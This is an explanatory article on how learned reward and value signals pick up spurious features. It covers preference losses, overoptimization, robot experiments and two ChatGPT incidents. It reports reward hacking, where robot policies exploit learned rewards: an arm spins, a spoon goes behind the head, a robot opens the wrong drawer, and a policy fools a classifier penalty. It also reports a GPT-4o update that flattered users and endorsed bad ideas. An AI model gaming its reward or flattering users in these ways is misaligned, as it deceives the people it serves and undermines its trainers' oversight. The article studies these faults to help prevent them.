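# Relevance filtering in learned reward and value signals

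## What it means for a reward signal to track what matters

A reward signal is a number that measures how well a learning system has done, and training adjusts the system to raise that number. The rules of chess determine the number for a chess program, but most of what people want from a robot or chatbot has no such rules, so engineers use a score learned from data, usually from human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The learned score responds to whatever accompanied the better behaviour in the data, including features that did not make it better, such as the length of an answer or a flattering tone. Relevance filtering is the attempt to learn scores that respond only to what makes an action better or worse.

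The policy is the system being trained. It chooses an action in a given situation; for a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole written answer. A reward model is a learned function that scores an answer or action, and its score replaces a human judge's during training. A value function is also learned, but it estimates the total future reward from a situation, or from a particular action taken in it. Research on language models mostly concerns the reward model. In games and robotics, where an early move may lead to reward much later, the value function matters just as much.

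### From preferences to a score

The usual way to train a language model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how the reward model is built. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, then use it to generate pairs of answers to the same prompt. A labeller marks the better answer in each pair, and the reward model learns from many of these comparisons. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a single linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a risk in this design, which is that the representation already encodes style and length, so the new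 layer can draw on them.

To get from labels to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r, it assumes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training picks the reward model that makes the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the loss

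L = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all pairs, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser. A pair whose winner leads by two points adds 0.13 to the sum; a pair whose winner trails by two adds 2.13. The loss contains no term for the reason behind a label, so any property that helps to predict the winner lowers it.

In the third phase reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to maximize

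average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The policy then contains an implicit reward, which is fitted to the same labels as a separate reward model would be and can pick up the same accidental correlates.

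### Relevant and spurious features

A reward model might compare two answers to the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" One is "102." The other praises the question, gives three paragraphs on the history of multiplication and answers "112." Correctness is a relevant feature because it helps determine how good an answer is, while length is a spurious one. If the longer answer in the training pairs was usually the more careful one, length will have predicted which answer was preferred, and a model trained on those pairs may score the longer, wrong answer higher. Researchers have studied this fault, called length bias, extensively.

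Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, state the ideal formally. Write C(y) for the relevant features of an answer and S(y) for the spurious ones. The true reward R* then satisfies

R*(x, y) = f(x, C(y)),

so that once the prompt and the relevant features are fixed, S(y) adds no information about R*. They also assume stability: with other labellers or another source of answers, the link from C(y) to the reward would stay the same, while the correlations that involve S(y) might not. The set S(y) may be very large, and nobody has a complete list of it.

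*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats counterfactual invariance as the ideal. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if changing an answer's length, while holding fixed everything that length does not influence, would not change its score. This is easy to confuse with statistical independence between scores and length, a simpler condition that both Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use as a training target. But a reward can be invariant to length without being independent of it. If the long answers in a dataset are correct more often, a perfect reward would average higher on them even though it ignored length, and forcing independence on it would remove some of the credit for correctness.

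### Worth and choice

A score meant to guide a choice needs features that are relevant to an action in two senses. They must contribute to the action's value, as correctness does, and they must differ between the available actions, so that they can affect the choice. A question's difficulty lowers the expected quality of every answer, but it is the same whichever answer the policy gives. Padding varies between answers but adds nothing to their value.

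The algebra of preferences already ignores part of what cannot guide a choice. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x), where b depends on the prompt alone. For two answers to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + b(x) − r(x, y₂) − b(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Every comparison comes out as before, and so does the top-scoring answer. The result also holds for a policy trained under the KL penalty. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the best such policy is

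π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding b(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by exp(b(x)/β), Z(x) grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. It follows that preference pairs cannot pin b(x) down at all.

Whether the shift b(x) is noise or signal depends on the decision. It matters when someone compares answers to different prompts, for instance to keep the best 30 per cent of a large dataset for further training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This did not change any ranking within a prompt. But on HelpSteer, a collection of answers with human ratings, the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale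 from 0 to 4. Some prompts in the collection had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed that information.

In tasks with many steps the value function splits along the same line. V(s) is the total future reward to expect from situation s under a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted, and Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the policy takes action a first. The difference is the advantage:

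A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a driving program can steer left, go straight or steer right, with Q-values of 101, 100 and 96, and picks each equally often. Then V is 99 and the advantages are +2, +1 and −3. Nearly all of each Q-value is common to the three actions, and only the small remainder can guide the choice. V(s) plays the part that b(x) played above: subtracting it leaves the best action in place. (Adding an arbitrary function of the situation to the *reward* at each step is less innocent, because actions influence which situations come next.)

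Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a neural network that computes V and A in separate streams and adds them to get Q. When the network was trained on the driving game Enduro, the streams came to depend on different parts of the screen. The value stream was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage stream was sensitive to very little until a car was immediately ahead. A car on the horizon affects how the game will go, so it is relevant in the first sense, but it doesn't yet affect which way to steer.

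The advantage stream is enough for choosing actions, but learning also needs an accurate V, because many algorithms correct the value estimate at one step using the estimate at the next, and errors in V affect both. In a simple corridor world, the two-stream network learned about as fast as an ordinary one when there were five actions, and did better when the experimenters added actions that had no effect. Other researchers have studied which situations a learner can merge without loss.

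A reward model must also give clearly different scores to the actions the policy is likely to take. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy currently produces, the true reward improves only slowly, because the objective is almost flat. An accurate reward model can still give scores that are close together, so the more accurate of two reward models can be the worse one to train on. A filter that removes spurious differences in score will also slow training if it leaves hardly any other differences.

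### How optimization enlarges a small error

In the 17 × 6 example, suppose the reward model scores the padded wrong answer half a point above the short right one. This is a mild error as a prediction about labellers, since it gives a 62 per cent chance that they will prefer the wrong answer. But if a policy is trained on this reward with β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer against the short one by exp(0.5/0.1), about 148. If the original model wrote one padded answer for every hundred short ones, the trained policy writes about three for every two short ones.

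The exponential would enlarge a deserved lead just as much as an undeserved one. The problem comes from selection, because the highest scores among many candidates go disproportionately to answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze the simplest case, in which the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true score, half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in the true score. Selecting for the learned score is then inefficient but never harmful, since the true score still rises. The true score can fall only if the relation between learned score and quality changes as the answers change. They give the example of length, where longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths the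 data never contained.

Labellers judged answers from the old policy, but optimization produces a new policy that writes different ones. Engineers therefore need to distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers on which they test a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, the answers a policy gives after training against that model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that accurate prediction on the data used to train the reward model does not guarantee accuracy on the policy-induced distribution.

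To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of a human judge, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization increased, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest, the gain in the large model's score followed d(α − κd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and κ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/(2κ) and falls back to zero at d = α/κ.

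More labels raise the limit on achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that this limit grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain tracked √log M closely. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about a quarter.

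Even this is a favourable case, because the judge that supplied the labels also defined the truth. Human labels can themselves be biased towards length or flattery. Wang and colleagues, in their work on causal rewards, count such correlations as error that more data cannot remove. Their argument is hard to fault, because collecting ten times as many labels with the same bias only reinforces it.

In reward hacking, the measured reward goes up without the thing it was meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a typical case in a training run on legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the learned reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many ran until they hit the length limit.

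### Features that resist the division

The example so far made the sorting easy, but extra words can be either useful or irrelevant. The answer "102, since 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42" is longer than "102" because it includes working that a reader can check. Deducting points for every word would penalize that working, while crediting every word would also reward the history of multiplication. As Gao and colleagues describe, informativeness makes an answer both longer and better. Length is therefore evidence of quality in the data, but a policy that optimizes for length produces longer answers with no more information in them.

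The obvious experiment would be to hold the content fixed and vary only the length, but this is seldom possible with text. Wang and colleagues observe that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into one of length 50 that differs in nothing else. Srivastava and colleagues face the same difficulty in reverse, because a language model that rewrites an answer to change its clarity can also change its length.

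A feature's relevance can also change from one prompt to the next. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, note that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another. A pupil learning to multiply and someone filling in an invoice may type the same prompt, but only the pupil needs to see the working. The formal ideal allows for context by making the reward a function of x as well as of C(y), but that helps only to the extent that x reveals what the person wanted. Where x doesn't reveal this, somebody has to decide what counts as relevant. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model list the relevant features. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that the "true" causality their method learns is the user's belief about what is true.

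## Robots trained on rewards that predicted preferences almost perfectly

With simulated robots, an experimenter can write the true reward as a formula, hide it from the learner, and then compare it with what the learner inferred. This is seldom possible with text. Tien and colleagues used this method in 2022 for the first systematic study of spurious features in rewards learned from preferences. Their reward models correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of unseen preferences, but policies trained on those models still did badly.

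They call the fault reward misidentification: the learned reward has a low error on held-out preferences, but a policy that maximizes it performs poorly on the true reward. (In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the reward is correct and the policy learns the wrong goal anyway.)

### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward decreases as the fingertip gets farther from the target and as the arm uses more torque. In Feeding, a robot arm carries a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and the reward also depends on how much food arrives, how much spills and how hard the robot presses. In Itch Scratching, the robot must touch a spot on a person's arm, move the point of contact at least a minimum distance each time, and keep the force below a limit.

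Tien and colleagues generated the preferences from the true reward rather than collecting them from people. They trained an expert policy on that reward, then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, from none to all in increments of 20 per cent. This gave 324 trajectories, or recorded attempts, of widely varying skill. They formed every possible pair, 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326, and labelled the attempt with the higher true reward as the preferred one. A small neural network learned from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each attempt as the sum of the scores of its steps. The test set held 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts, produced in the same way. These conditions were favourable because the labels contained no errors and the network's input included everything the true reward depended on.

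| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test preferences | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

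A bad policy does not prove that the reward was bad, because reinforcement learning may have failed to find the behaviour that the reward scores highest. The last two rows of the table rule this out, since the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, the policy trained on the learned reward also did much worse than the one trained on the true reward. But there the learned reward scored the better policy at 816 and the worse one at 191, which points to a failure of policy training.

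More comparisons helped in some tasks but not others. As the number of pairs increased from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 5.7 to 43.7 to 60.3 per cent, while in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3 per cent. In Reacher, test accuracy improved from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent between the smallest and largest datasets, but the resulting policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

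### The spoon behind the head

The error in Feeding is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Let d be how far the spoon is behind the mouth, in centimetres, with negative values when it is in front. A spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth has d = −20, one at the mouth has d = 0, and one 15 cm behind it has d = 15. If we ignore food and force, the true reward at each step is −|d|. Suppose the network learns d instead.

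Under both the true reward and the learned one, an attempt that stops 20 cm short of the mouth earns −20 per step, one that stops 5 cm short earns −5, and one that reaches the mouth earns 0. The two formulas agree whenever the spoon stays in front of the face, so both would score perfectly on a test that compares only such attempts. But a spoon held 15 cm behind the mouth earns −15 per step under the true reward and +15 under the learned one. Over 100 steps, the learned reward gives 1,500 points for this and 0 for feeding the person, and it gives even more if the spoon moves further back.

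The real data were a little less one-sided, since a few attempts went past the mouth. If 2 test pairs in 100 depended on such an attempt and the learned formula got only those 2 wrong, its accuracy would still be 98 per cent. Training a policy on that formula then makes such attempts common.

This case challenges the idea of relevance filtering because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant to the true reward, but the network used it in the wrong form. When Tien and colleagues removed all the inputs that had no bearing on the task, results on Feeding did not improve. A filter that separates relevant features from spurious ones would have kept the input that caused the problem.

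### Reading a reward through its gradients

Tien and colleagues diagnosed these errors with gradient saliency maps, which Michaud, Gleave and Russell had adapted from image classifiers to learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). The method runs a recorded attempt through the network with its weights fixed and computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input at each step. A positive derivative means that slightly increasing that input would have raised the reward. The derivative of the formula d above is +1 everywhere, while that of −|d| is +1 in front of the mouth and −1 behind it. The map of the learned Feeding reward showed a nearly constant positive gradient, whereas the gradient of a correct reward would have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

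A derivative describes only small changes, so Tien and colleagues also plotted how far each input ranged during an attempt. The plots explained why the policy trained on Reacher folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. In the training data, high-reward states had slightly higher joint velocities, and the learned reward had a small positive gradient on velocity to match. With a gradient of, say, 0.05, a velocity of 2 adds only 0.1 to the reward, but a velocity of 200 adds 10. The maps also showed that the reward wrongly increased as the fingertip moved away from the target along one axis, and that it encouraged torque at one joint instead of penalizing it.

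Michaud and colleagues had already found that saliency maps can show which inputs change a learned reward without showing whether the change affects the best course of action. They trained a reward on a small grid world in which an agent gets 1 for stepping onto a goal block, which covers the block. A saliency map suggested that the learned reward depended only on the picture after the move, and tests with hand-made pictures then showed that it gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible. Even an empty grid scored close to 1. In a new grid with two goals, the learned reward gave quite different numbers from the true one, yet a policy trained on it did almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward.

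In the robot experiments, the maps were also made after the failure. A small positive gradient on velocity explains why the arm spins, but someone inspecting the map beforehand probably would not have identified that gradient as dangerous.

### Distractors, larger networks, noisy labels and hidden food

Eight of the 13 numbers that the Reacher reward received as input were distractors: the joint angles (as sines and cosines), the joint velocities and the coordinates of the target, whose distance from the fingertip was already an input. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed distractors. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this pruning. Their method starts with 80 per cent of the input connections missing, then regularly cuts the weakest remaining connections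 and adds others where the gradient of the training loss is largest. It outperformed several alternatives in simulated control tasks padded with random inputs. But random inputs are easier to prune because they don't predict the labels. Joint velocity in Reacher did predict them slightly, so a rule that adds connections where they reduce the loss may keep it.

Larger reward networks did not reliably produce better policies. To find out why, Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions and is designed to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy. A larger network's extra capacity had gone into matching the true reward on the training data, where its distance from the true reward was 0.210, against 0.233 for a smaller network. In the situations that arose during policy training, the larger network was further from the true reward, at 0.707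 against 0.598.

Label noise had a similar effect. In one experiment, the simulated labeller chose winners with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the better attempt, which made fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong. In another, it skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but policy performance collapsed. Some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent trained on less data.

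The experiment with hidden features shows that a learned reward can require information that a policy doesn't. Tien and colleagues removed the information about food from the inputs in Feeding. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, because carrying a spoon steadily to the mouth doesn't require information about the food. With a reward learned without that information, success was 4 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents on the way. With the matching reward that included the food information, success was 97.3 per cent, well above the figure in the main results, so preference learning can succeed at this task under some conditions.

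In the Itch Scratching task, the robot remained unable to scratch despite more data, a larger network, perfect labels, full information and the removal of distractors. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model one more input, an indicator of whether a valid scratch had just occurred. The raw inputs already determined that indicator, but the network had not learned to compute it from them. This is a second kind of failure, which removing irrelevant inputs cannot fix.

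### Asking for better comparisons

All these policies ended up far from the training data, so Tien and colleagues tried penalizing them for leaving it. They trained a classifier to tell situations in the training data from those that arose in policy training, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty weights they tried helped, and the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well.

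Tien and colleagues put more hope in wider data coverage and in collecting new comparisons as training proceeds. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had found in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that a reward trained only on comparisons from the start of training could produce a Pong player that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same volley repeated endlessly. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns. In the Feeding example, somebody would see the spoon go behind the head and mark that attempt as worse. Tien and colleagues tested the idea in a preliminary experiment of 50 rounds. In each round they compared ten attempts from the latest policy with one another and with the old data, then updated the reward and the policy. The reward still had a very low test error, and the policy still performed poorly. This result casts doubt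 on the idea but does not refute it, because they tried only one schedule, which starts from a reward that is already wrong.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied the harder case where the recordings are fixed and the learner can only choose which of them to ask about. They use "reward confusion" to mean that the learned reward depends on a spurious feature instead of the relevant one it accompanies in the recordings. In several grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Skilled agents stop at the goal, so still water predicts success, but an agent can make the water still by stopping anywhere.

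Their method, IMPEC, picks the recording whose rank would be most informative about the reward, then uses comparisons to find its place in a sorted list. Each placement implies a comparison with every other recording on the list. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, largely because fewer runs learned the spurious goal. But the evidence is thin, because with five runs per task, only one of six improvements was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two established methods for choosing informative pairs were mostly indistinguishable from choosing pairs at random.

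Chen and colleagues also report that the ordinary method needed ten times as much data as IMPEC to become equally consistent. They compare 1,500 pairs with IMPEC's initial 150, leaving out the 150 further questions it used for sorting. Counting those, the ratio is five. More comparisons did eventually help here, unlike in Reacher. The recordings included some from an almost random policy, which presumably sometimes stopped in the wrong place. Choosing different questions cannot help if the recordings never contain still water away from the goal.

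Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, gave a simulated robot the task of picking up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model predicted 98 per cent of preferences correctly, but only 54 per cent once the colours were swapped. Their method adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the network's representation of an attempt into a part that lies along the representation of the reason and a remainder. It then trains the reward so that the first part explains the preference and the remainder gives both attempts the same score. Together with a second task in which the larger cube was blue, this raised accuracy after the swap to 82 per cent, and to 91 per cent with twice as many comparisons. Methods without this split gained little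 from extra comparisons. All the preferences and reasons were synthetic, so it remains open how well the method works with reasons people give.

People also differ in what they manage to teach. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that a feature people control carefully varies little across their demonstrations, while one they neglect varies widely. Their robot tells the person which feature they neglected and asks for new demonstrations. With 12 participants and a physical arm, this improved the learned reward slightly, whereas extra demonstrations without the explanation made it slightly worse. Their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replaces the new demonstrations with preference pairs that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions.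 Both methods need a list of candidate features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The list already contains the *distance* to a person, so the spoon error could not arise.

### Testing a reward on the policy's own failures

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the problem on a physical robot and shows that a rising success rate can hide it. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. In simulation, this training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrongly opening the upper drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the wrong-drawer rate. On the real arm, policies trained with Robometer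 opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, up from 8.3 per cent before training.

Robometer had looked accurate because most failures are easy to recognize. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. It outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures were a minority of all failures, so they hardly affected the average.

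The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that light training makes a type of outcome more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all the attempts it can replace. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little, and this did not require the reward to rank the wrong drawer above the right one.

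This gives engineers a check that needs no policy training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, score them with the reward model and see whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object the instruction did not name back to its original position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. In these, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done almost nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials and succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies. Like methods that use a robot's instructions to mask its inputs, the fix relies on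 the instruction to determine what is relevant.

The check works only if someone has thought of the failure and the starting policy already produces it occasionally. Opening the wrong drawer meets both conditions. A Reacher arm that starts with random movements would rarely, if ever, spin at full speed, so the check would probably have failed to flag the reward that trained the arm to spin that way.

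## Two ChatGPT faults traced to reward signals

The robot rewards failed in simulators and laboratories, but OpenAI has described two cases in which reward signals changed ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, in ways the company had not intended. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter people and endorse bad ideas. From late 2025, newer models mentioned goblins more and more often in their metaphors.

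### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025, and complaints began at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists more serious forms, including answers that fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions.

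OpenAI trains ChatGPT on many reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the result depends on the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

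An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user approval scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though the scores are the same. Several small changes can also add up to a reversal. If three changes each move the balance 0.15 points towards flattery, any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.25, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but separate tests cannot reveal such a reversal.

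OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, write that teams examining the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### Why the tests looked good

The combined model still had to pass a review. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

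The A/B test was weak evidence because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval would likely do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers had improved. The offline evaluations didn't have this weakness, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

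The only warning came from people. OpenAI's experts talk with each new model before launch, and some reported that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

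Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring a version from late March, which took about 24 hours. But that version was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The new thumbs signal can therefore explain only why sycophancy got worse in April.

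OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help less than it seems to, since users in the A/B test had also come back more often, and someone who enjoys flattery may go on enjoying it for months. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would need deeper changes to training. Researchers have since tried adjusting the weights of separately scored written criteria.

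### How goblins became common

The second fault took months to trace. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI examined its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

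The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

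The system prompt explained part of this, but the habit was also growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others from the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

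The comparison has to stay within a task because some tasks get higher scores than others. Suppose a model answers a physics question 100 times. Ten answers mention goblins and average 8.4 points, while the other 90 average 8.0. It also writes 100 jokes, of which 90 mention goblins and average 4.4 points, while the other ten average 4.0. Answers with goblins score 0.4 points higher in both tasks. But if an engineer pools all 200 answers, those with goblins average 4.8 and those without average 7.6, so the reward appears to penalize goblins by 2.8 points. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this distortion, just as b(x) cancels in a preference pair.

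The audit found that the word was correlated with higher reward, which is enough to expect training to make the word more common, as happened with the robot that opened the wrong drawer. The word itself may not have raised the score, since playful answers may have scored higher and also happened to contain more goblins. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and rescoring the answer would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

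The repair depends on which explanation is right. If the reward responded to a whimsical style, it would still favour answers with other whimsical words after two words were removed from the training data. OpenAI did find the same tic with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### From one personality to the others

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the two creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. If the rate with the prompt rose from 10 to 40 in every 10,000 answers, for example, the rate without it might rise from 1 to 4. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

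The growth was much more uneven in the released models. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881 per cent in the Nerdy personality, 737 per cent in Quirky and 64 per cent in the default, and fell in Professional and Efficient. Other training and each personality's prompt also affected these figures, so they do not refute the transfer, but they suggest that most users saw only a weak form of it.

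OpenAI describes a second way the habit can spread, through fine-tuning data that includes earlier models' answers. If training rewards playful answers and some of these mention goblins, the model will mention goblins more often, and so will the fine-tuning data drawn from its answers. Fine-tuning makes whatever is in its examples more likely, so the habit can then grow without the reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

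Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small language models on answers that mention goblins, using one of 15 system prompts each time, and then counted mentions of goblins under the other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 50.5 per cent under the others. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, similar in tone to Nerdy, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. The researchers' explanation is that a model has a default persona which influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes its behaviour under all of them.

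Earlier training also affected how widely a habit spread. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under a different prompt. The sycophancy spread more widely than it did without the goblin training, and the gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. These results make direct transfer from a distinctive personality seem less inevitable and suggest that the fine-tuning data may have caused much of the spread. But the small models learned from examples rather than a reward, whereas OpenAI observed the transfer during reinforcement learning.

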